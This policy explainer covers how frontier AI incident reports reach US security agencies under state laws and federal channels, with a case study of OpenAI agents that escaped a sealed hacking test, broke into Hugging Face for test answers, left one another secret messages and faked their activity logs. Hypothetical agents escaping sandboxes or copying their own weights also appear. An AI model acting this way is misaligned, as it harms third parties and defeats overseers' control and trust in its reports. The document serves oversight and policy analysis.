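# How Frontier AI Incident Reports Reach US National Security and Intelligence Agencies

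## The incidents, the agencies and the information gap

Frontier AI incident reporting is the practice by which companies that build the most capable AI models tell public authorities about thefts, abuses and serious failures of those models. State legislatures call these companies frontier developers and define them by the computing power used in training and, for some duties, by revenue. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of December 2026, information about incidents reaches the US federal government through state reporting laws, voluntary reports and a demand from the White House. No single federal statute covers incident reporting. In an explainer of 16 September 2026, the broadcaster CNA found no general duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

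The federal bodies with the most use for facts about frontier AI incidents are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Director of National Intelligence. Their jobs differ, and which of them needs a given report depends largely on the AI's role in the incident.

### Target, tool and source

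In some incidents, the AI is the target. For example, an intruder might steal an engineer's password and copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, to a server abroad. Whoever has the copy could then run the model, and the developer could not refuse their requests or close their accounts.

Cyber misuse is different because the attacker doesn't need to break into the developer. A criminal gang could open a dozen accounts on a public chatbot and use it to write the code that locks up a hospital's computers. The victim is the hospital, which may never have dealt with the developer.

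In a control incident, the AI itself is the source of the harm, so no criminal gang needs to be involved. For example, a developer might give an AI agent a hacking exercise inside a sealed test network. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by running programs and using websites. Without being told to, the agent gets out to the internet through a badly configured gateway and breaks into a third party's database to look for the answer.

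The theft is a crime against the developer, so it belongs with the FBI, and also with the intelligence agencies if the thief works for a foreign state. The evidence is mostly the developer's own server logs. The hospital case also has a criminal to pursue, but the evidence includes customers' conversations with the chatbot, so privacy law becomes relevant. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies that share technical details of attacks, and both cases involve an attack in the ordinary sense. The escaped agent fits less easily because there is a victim but no obvious culprit. State laws on "critical safety incidents" cover some events of this kind. According to CNA, federal prosecutors could also argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

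The boundaries between these categories are unclear in places. M S Raunak of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, and Peter Cihon of CAISI, which sits inside NIST, sketched a classification at a workshop in May 2026. Their slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), list model theft as an attack on AI, but they put one form of distillation, in which a hostile actor uses a developer's model to train an uncensored version, under misuse. A rival can therefore copy much of a model's capability without causing an event that anyone would log as a break-in. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server would also be hard to classify, since the loss is the same as in a theft even though no one stole the weights.

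### What counts as an incident

The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident predates AI agents. Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. Examples include altering data, reading it or blocking access to it without the right to do so. The definition also covers any occurrence that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or rules of acceptable use. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's general handbook by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is the standard reference for security teams.

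Raunak and Cihon started from a version of that definition with "AI system" in place of "information system". It easily covers theft of weights, poisoned training data and malicious inputs. They put everything else into a second category, "AI-induced incidents", where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. That category included both the state-backed hacker with many accounts and the model that games its test. The grouping was rough, and the agencies soon needed a finer one.

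On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, which define an "SI control incident". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in the National Law Review, a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, provided the operator imposed them to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. Because these measures can be implicit, an operator need not have written down that the agent should stay out of other people's databases. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident, although one was imminent or a reasonable observer could have foreseen it.

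The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorized payment. The definition also differs from "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, reserved that phrase for failures of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident can be brief and harmless.

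"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. Under the October definition, an agent that obeys a command an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is known as prompt injection, acted on instructions, though the wrong person gave them. The same goes for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. The distinction is reasonable because the two kinds of incident need different responses. If an attacker steered the agent, the remedy is to find the attacker and fix the vulnerability, and Raunak and Cihon had already listed prompt injection as an attack on AI. If nobody steered it, the developer has to work out what in the model or its training produced the behaviour, and whether other copies will do the same.

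In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, who sells security services to companies that get attacked, called this exclusion a blind spot. He seems to overstate the gap in coverage, because a hijacked agent that breaks into a company's systems is still an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But he has a practical point, because the owner of the breached database sees the same intrusion whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the agent acted on its own. Only the record of what the agent read and did can show which happened, and the developer usually has that record.

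The two federal definitions also overlap more than the contrast between target and source implies. An agent that breaks out of its test network and into someone else's system has caused a cybersecurity incident for the victim. It has arguably caused one for its operator too, since a breach of security policy is enough. The Government Accountability Office's version of the general definition, quoted in the Control Global trade column *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* (2024), covers such violations "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". One event can therefore require two reports to different offices, each covering a different aspect of it.

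### What each agency can do with a report

The government can collect an incident report and warn others, investigate a crime, evaluate the model, or regulate the company. No federal body does all four for AI.

| Body | What it is | What it can do with a report | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Civilian cyber defence agency and national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure | Collect cyber incident reports, warn other likely victims, help coordinate the response | Power to prosecute, or to license AI developers |
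| FBI | Investigative and domestic counterintelligence agency in the Justice Department | Open a case, obtain evidence through the courts, trace the attacker, refer the case to prosecutors | An obvious role where there is neither a suspected crime nor a threat to national security |
| NSA and its AI security center | Signals intelligence agency in the Department of War (formerly Defense) | Compare the report with foreign intelligence, publish technical warnings, help test models | Power to police companies at home |
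| CAISI | Testing and standards office at NIST | Test the model for the reported behaviour, write guidance, pass findings to other agencies | Power to compel a company to hand anything over |
| Director of National Intelligence | Head of the intelligence community and the president's principal intelligence adviser | Set intelligence agencies to work on a foreign connection, brief the president, propose reporting rules | Regulatory power over companies |

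CAISI is the least familiar of these agencies and works most closely with the models. It is the government's main contact for developers on testing, and Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also chairs TRAINS, a task force on national security testing. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed the other members as the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), the Energy Department, the Department of War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI therefore has a ready way to pass what it learns in testing to CISA and the NSA. The FBI was not on the list, so a finding that pointed to a crime would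 have had to reach it some other way.

Regulation does little to inform security agencies about AI incidents. According to CNA, Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are. Both powers concern what a company tells investors and customers, and neither requires a developer to report anything to a security agency.

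The Super Intelligence Force's job includes deciding whether that should change. President Trump created this White House task force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. His announcement, published in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders, so one of them does have enforcement powers. The Force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. Clayton has made incident reporting a priority. He said of AI products that hack other people's websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", in remarks published in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

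The offices' names also changed that autumn. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. CAISI, which had been the AI Safety Institute until 2025, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis in Mondaq, pointed out that the order did not change which technologies federal law covers; that would take an act of Congress.

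### What only the developer has

An inspector can examine a failed pipeline, but the evidence of an agent misbehaving during training is on the developer's computers and, if the agent got out, on the victim's. Judging by the October practices, an investigator would probably want the following: the model weights and intermediate checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), the test environment, network logs, the agent's reasoning traces, and the actions it attempted but that the controls rejected. All of this is private property. The model is often unreleased, so an outsider cannot even query it.

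Access to the model would not be enough to establish what happened. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST noted in its report on its May workshop that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may also miss a change in the model's behaviour or an unauthorized action by an agent. If the developer did not keep the original record, it may be impossible to reconstruct the event.

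Victims, sometimes including the government, have their own evidence. But a victim's logs show what reached its systems and little about why, and they are kept for a limited time. The Mitiga executive put the typical retention period at 90 days and noted that OpenAI told Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened. With typical retention, Australia's logs of the breach could have been deleted six days later.

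CAISI's agreements do not close this gap. In March, NIST listed the terms of memoranda of understanding, three of which were with frontier developers. The terms were access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of evaluation results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers could attack the safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May. Nothing in the March list covers a developer's internal records of an incident, so CAISI can know a model's abilities in some detail without learning what a copy of it did in a recent incident.

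Existing law does not reliably close this gap either. CNA concluded that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or industry-specific rule. Most near-misses fit that description, and they are the events an agency could learn from before anyone gets hurt.

The government can learn of some incidents without a report from the company. The NSA might detect stolen weights in foreign hands, the FBI may hear first from a victim, and outside researchers have traced some AI agents' activity. These sources work best for thefts and attacks, where someone outside the company has noticed something, and worst for control incidents that stayed within the company.

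### Sharing, reporting and response

People use these three words loosely, but the differences affect what a company may or must do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that presenters at the May workshop compared them by purpose, timing, direction and participants.

Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and government to support learning and prevention. Any party can share with any other, and no incident is required. For example, a developer might warn its competitors about a new way to get past safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory reporting.

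Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. Notice normally goes one way, from company to authority, within a fixed time. Its purpose is awareness and oversight, so what gets reported depends mostly on the legal definition of an incident. If the escaped agent's conduct falls outside that definition, the reporting period never begins.

In incident response, the company's staff and the affected parties work in real time to contain and repair the damage. In the hypothetical theft, this means cutting off the intruder and changing the passwords. For the escaped agent, it means shutting it down, pausing similar agents and telling the owner of the database.

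A single phone call to the FBI on the night of a theft can be all three, which causes problems. The workshop presenters warned against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, since companies that fear this will share less. They also warned against deadlines too short for proper analysis. Long deadlines are just as worrying, because the stranger's database stays open during the analysis.

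They also warned that a reporting mandate does not create the capacity to respond. Clayton's aims for the Force combine the two, with a timely and comprehensive reporting process through which companies and agencies can identify harms and coordinate their response. This requires federal staff who can read an agent's logs when they arrive. The workshop drew more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and afterward NIST was still planning the update to its general handbook, which would include a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

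## State incident reports and how they reach federal agencies

Only state laws require frontier developers, as a class, to report serious incidents involving their models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 California's is the only such requirement in force.

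Under all three laws, the developer normally reports to a state office, and state officials may then forward the report. The FBI or CISA learns of an incident this way only if it fits the state's definition, the developer reports it, and an official decides to forward the report. Most incidents that security agencies would care about don't fit the definition.

### What counts in California

The duty to report covers any company, regardless of revenue, that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, called "large frontier developers," have some extra duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI. Others may have crossed the threshold without announcing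 it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weight theft or tampering: someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materializes and does harm.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
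- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the manner of the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

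If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights to a server abroad and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to California, even though the NSA would badly want to know about it. A gang's use of a chatbot to lock up a hospital's computers also falls outside California's definition of a reportable incident, even if patients die, because the gang never touched the weights, the developer never lost control of the model, and an attack directed by people can't count as a catastrophic harm. The Institute for Law & AI makes the same point about all cyberattacks under human direction, "no matter how large the scale". If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a stranger's database without injuring anyone or doing more than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the agent deceived the developer in the process.

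Legislators narrowed the definition to meet opponents' objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes they made, including one that limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that reports of mass death or enormous damage will tell the government little that it doesn't already know. That seems right for the catastrophic category, but it's less true of a single injury, where the victim's family may not know that an AI model was involved.

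### From the developer to Cal OES

Under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer files its report with Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to attach logs, identify the victim, describe the attack in technical detail or list the other authorities it has told. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it doesn't have to.

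The deadline is 15 days from "discovering" the critical safety incident, but the section does not define discovery. That leaves room for delay, particularly when the incident involves deception. A company still investigating whether its model deceived it, and whether the episode demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, could argue that it has so far discovered only an anomaly.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell "an authority" that suits the nature of the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The Assembly committee's analysis describes this as a report to law enforcement, but the statute leaves the choice of authority largely to the developer. If an AI agent were loose in a power company's network, the FBI would be an obvious choice. The local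 police might also satisfy the text, though they could do much less about the incident. This is the only provision of SB 53 that can require a company to contact a federal agency directly, and it does so only if a federal agency is the appropriate authority.

The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, it therefore takes effect only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused more than $1 billion in property damage. If an agent is about to cause its first injury and has not done damage on that scale, the rule does not apply unless the agent has also deceived its developer in a way that qualifies.

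It's also unclear whether the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would file both. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and the committee's analysis describes the developer as reporting within 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent. If the notice does replace the report, a developer that phones the police on the first day might never have to report to Cal OES, and the state office would miss the most dangerous incidents.

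Ordinary reports go to a secure web portal at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page names no federal agency that receives copies. It promotes free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a cybersecurity network for state and local bodies, but doesn't connect that network with the AI reports.

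Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Section 22757.13 gives it no power to demand further documents, question staff or inspect the model, so a reviewer who needs more than the developer's "short and plain statement" has to rely on the developer to provide it voluntarily. The Attorney General can sue over violations, for penalties of up to $1 million, but this is much less useful against a company that files a thin report meeting all four requirements than against one that files nothing.

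### The power to send reports to Washington

The Attorney General or Cal OES "may transmit" reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When doing so, they "shall strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

State officials don't have to forward any report, however serious the incident, but if they do forward one, they must weigh the risks, including those to the developer's trade secrets. National security appears only as another of these risks, although it would be the main reason to send a report if a foreign state had stolen a model and people had died. Officials must consider the risks "when transmitting reports", which suggests that legislators had in mind the dangers of sending reports rather than of withholding them, though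 a generous reading could include the risk of leaving the FBI uninformed.

The clause also leaves out most of what an official would need in order to use it:

- A recipient. "The federal government" could mean CISA, the FBI, CAISI or any other agency. If a model has deceived its monitors, CAISI is the office that could test it, but an emergency-services official in Sacramento may not know that.
- A deadline. The developer has 15 days and the state has as long as it likes. Victims often keep their logs for only about 90 days, so a slow review could cost federal investigators half of the evidence.
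- A secure channel. There is no rule on how a report should travel, who in Washington may read it, or whether the recipient may use it against the company that filed it.

Cal OES could fix much of this without new legislation by agreeing with CISA, the FBI and CAISI on contact points, an encrypted channel and a target time for forwarding reports, such as two days. The clause does not forbid such an agreement, and there is no public sign that one exists.

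Federal agencies might value developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments more than incident reports. Section 22757.12, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries can cover unreleased models and are required even if nobody has been hurt. But the clause's power to transmit covers only incident reports and reports from certain employees. Cal OES must also restrict access to reports on internal use to personnel with a "specific need to know".

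This isn't an outright ban, but an official who wanted to send a summary to CAISI would have no express authority to do so and would have to get past a confidentiality rule, so most probably wouldn't send it. Arnold and Llerena call such limits confusing because assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information that bears on national security. The limits may be partly accidental. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish the assessments and had companies send confidential summaries to the state instead. Documents can be kept from the public and still be shared with the NSA, but the final text doesn't distinguish between publishing them and sharing them with federal agencies.

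Employees can also report directly to federal agencies. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they take certain concerns to the Attorney General or "a federal authority", which would include the FBI. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

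This part of the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The Institute for Law & AI quotes a version in which a theft of weights counts if it causes loss of property, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that the definition covers foundation models generally. The broader definition protects more employees, perhaps including much of a company's security staff, but does not add to what the company itself must report. Contractors get no protection, although developers often use them for safety testing. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages. The institute also notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks, so an employee may struggle to find the right person to call.

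### Public records and the yearly report

California exempts three kinds of document from its Public Records Act: incident reports sent to Cal OES, reports on internal-use assessments and covered employees' reports. The exemption gives developers a reason to be candid, but it applies only to California's agencies. If Cal OES sends a copy of a report to CISA, a request to CISA for it falls under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions. California's exemption may not cover a count of the reports Cal OES has received or forwarded, so an outsider might still be able to obtain one.

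From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and has no federal recipient. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives the same date for the first edition.

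The Cal OES report will probably be of little use to security agencies. So few companies are subject to the law that even a total incident count could identify one of them, which gives Cal OES a reason to write very little. Cal OES also doesn't have to state how many reports it passed on, to whom, or how quickly. The first edition may record no incidents, given how the office has interpreted the definition of an incident so far.

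### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act put a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in charge, and its reporting provisions are in *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois enacted its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) that summer. The table compares both laws' terms with California's.

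| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
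| Recipient of ordinary reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Power to share with federal bodies | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to "the federal government" | The office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" | The agency or the Attorney General may send incident reports to "the federal government" |
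| Limits on sharing | Must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security; power doesn't extend to internal-use summaries | May consider the same risks | Same as California |
| State public-records exemption | Yes | Yes, including for reports sent on to other bodies | Yes |
| First yearly report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

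Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois start date. That date is consistent with the statute, in which the safety frameworks and outside audits begin in 2028 but the section on incident reports has no separate later date.

New York's law gives federal agencies the best chance of receiving information. Its office can forward the internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. The law also lists reasons to share, such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and it lets the office decide how much weight to give trade secrets. But none of the three laws names a federal recipient, sets a deadline for forwarding or provides a secure channel. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" doesn't explicitly mention federal agencies, though it probably includes them.

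The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois also removes most of the room for delay that "discovering" leaves in California. But their 72-hour deadlines apply to the same narrow set of events as California's rule. Illinois copied California's four categories word for word, and Arnold and Llerena say New York's definition is identical too. If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's model weights and no one has been injured, the developer does not have to report the theft in any of the three states.

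All three laws also let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state has designated one. The standard can be a law, regulation or guidance, but its incident reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. California and New York may designate a standard. Illinois must do so, but only if the standard also requires independent audits similar to the state's own, so Illinois may have nothing to designate for now.

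If a state did designate a federal standard, a developer could report under that standard and might never file with California or Illinois, because the standard need not require a report to the state. New York requires the developer to send its office a copy at the same time. A developer that chose the federal standard and then failed to meet it would violate state law, so a state attorney general could end up enforcing guidance that is voluntary at the federal level.

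### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sealed hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. Within days, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the breach. It injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was not reportable as weight theft, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The remaining ground for reporting was deception, which they analyzed element by element.

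They weren't sure the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But perhaps they were using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide it. Evidence on that point arrived in late August. According to Mission Local, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log deceives whoever reads it, whatever the machine intends. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system and not its security staff. But the scoring system belonged to OpenAI, and the agents had also broken out of its network controls. The deception element now looks satisfied.

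SB 53 also requires that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, as when researchers set a trap to see whether a model will lie to them. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was too broad in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. One could argue that a hacking test with the safety filters off invites a model to get around controls, but OpenAI had put the agents in a sealed network to contain them, and escaping it wasn't part of the test. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, and they seem to be right.

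They found the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They wrote that better hacking skills make a disaster more possible, but so do most improvements in AI models, and that a breach with no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

This element concerns risk, however, so the small amount of actual harm can't settle it. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and the agents did both at once. OpenAI's own account would also make it awkward to argue that the episode showed no material increase in risk. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous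 actions nobody directed.

But this element is hard to apply. The Act sets no baseline for "increased", which might mean riskier than the previous model or riskier than the developer had believed a day earlier. The wording also ties the risk to the manner of the deception, so on a strict reading the faked logs themselves would have to demonstrate the greater danger, and the break-in wouldn't count. A court could go either way, though the case for a duty to report is much stronger than it was in July.

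Cal OES took the opposite view. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so there was no public evidence of faked logs yet. Cal OES doesn't seem to have changed its position. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't address the deception category. Mission Local also reported that the law hadn't covered later disclosures of unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

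Whether OpenAI missed a deadline would also depend on when it discovered the deception. The outside investigators can't help establish that date, because they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated and handled the incident. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the suit as resting on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The missing report would probably feature prominently if his lawyers had thought it was an easy violation to prove, but this is weak evidence because unfair competition claims can be built on breaches of other laws.

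Arnold and Llerena's wider complaint is that a developer has to know too much before the duty to report applies. Investigations are often meant to find out whether an agent deceived its developer and whether the episode shows greater danger. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological capabilities or a security failure. Developers could send officials a simple notice at first and a fuller report later. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to refine the rules and demand details, such as how the test environment was built and how long the developer took to notice the breach.

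Model theft and intrusions into other companies' systems should be rare enough to report every time, and they are the cases in which federal agencies have the most to do. Agents break minor rules so often that an emergency-services office would soon stop reading the reports if it received one for every violation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI publicly asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, although the company had opposed the law's vetoed predecessor.

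### Whether any state report has reached a federal agency

There is no public evidence that any developer has filed a critical safety incident report with California, or that the state has passed one to a federal agency. New York and Illinois can't have passed anything on, because their laws aren't yet in force. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

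This silence is limited evidence, because reports are confidential and Cal OES doesn't have to announce what it forwards. In the biggest test so far, Cal OES held that the Hugging Face breach wasn't reportable, so it probably had no report to send. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, in remarks that KQED repeated, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. If federal agencies heard about it early, they probably heard from the companies involved rather than the state.

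## Voluntary reports to CISA, the FBI, the NSA and CAISI

A developer can also report an incident directly to a federal agency. As of December 2026, this is the most likely way for the federal government to learn of a frontier AI incident. With few exceptions, the company decides whether to report, which agency to tell and how much to disclose. The choice of agency matters because they need different information. CISA needs the technical traces of an attack so that it can warn other possible victims, the FBI needs evidence, and CAISI and the NSA need to know why a model behaved as it did.

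### CISA's public form

Any organization can report a cyber incident through CISA's online portal. Federal civilian agencies must report, and CISA encourages everyone else to do so (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*, 2026). On 9 November, CISA released a new version of the form, with more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. Other questions use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts can connect reports that look unrelated. CISA also cut duplicate questions and wanted to help analysts prioritize reports (Pogorelec, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, 2026).

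The form suits a theft of model weights because ATT&CK covers acts such as using a stolen password and transferring a large amount of data to a foreign server. If the same group attacked two developers in a month, CISA's analysts could notice and warn other developers. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said the purpose was to turn "one organization's detection" into "another's protection".

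The form is much less suited to reporting an escaped agent. The owner of the breached database saw an ordinary intrusion and could fill in the form easily, but the developer would have to describe its own test in terms meant for an adversary's campaign. The form's questions about malware and insiders are unlikely to bring out the most useful facts, which would be the agent's instructions, its reasoning and why the controls failed.

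Some of this reporting will soon be mandatory. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements take effect only with a final rule, which CISA sent to the White House's regulatory review office on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target. The rule was still there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect early in 2027 and cover most companies above small-business size in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. These include information technology, so the large frontier developers would probably be covered.

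This would change the reporting of weight theft more than any of the state laws would. A substantial loss of confidentiality would trigger the duty to report even if no one was hurt, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights, the developer would probably have three days to tell CISA.

Control incidents would mostly remain outside the rule. According to the National Law Review, a company has to experience an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" its information or systems. The owner of the database would meet that test if it were large enough and in a covered sector. The developer whose agent broke in might not, because its own systems may be intact. Near-misses would not count, because this definition omits the general federal definition's reference to imminent danger.

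Companies are also exempt from reporting to CISA if they report to another federal agency that already has an information-sharing agreement with it, so a developer would not have to file twice. The final text may be narrower than the proposal, because many commenters asked CISA to reduce the burden and clarify the definitions.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and its AI playbook

CISA has a second channel for companies it works with regularly, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which it set up in 2021. The JCDC brings technology and security companies together with government partners including the FBI and the NSA, so a company that shares information through it can reach several agencies at once.

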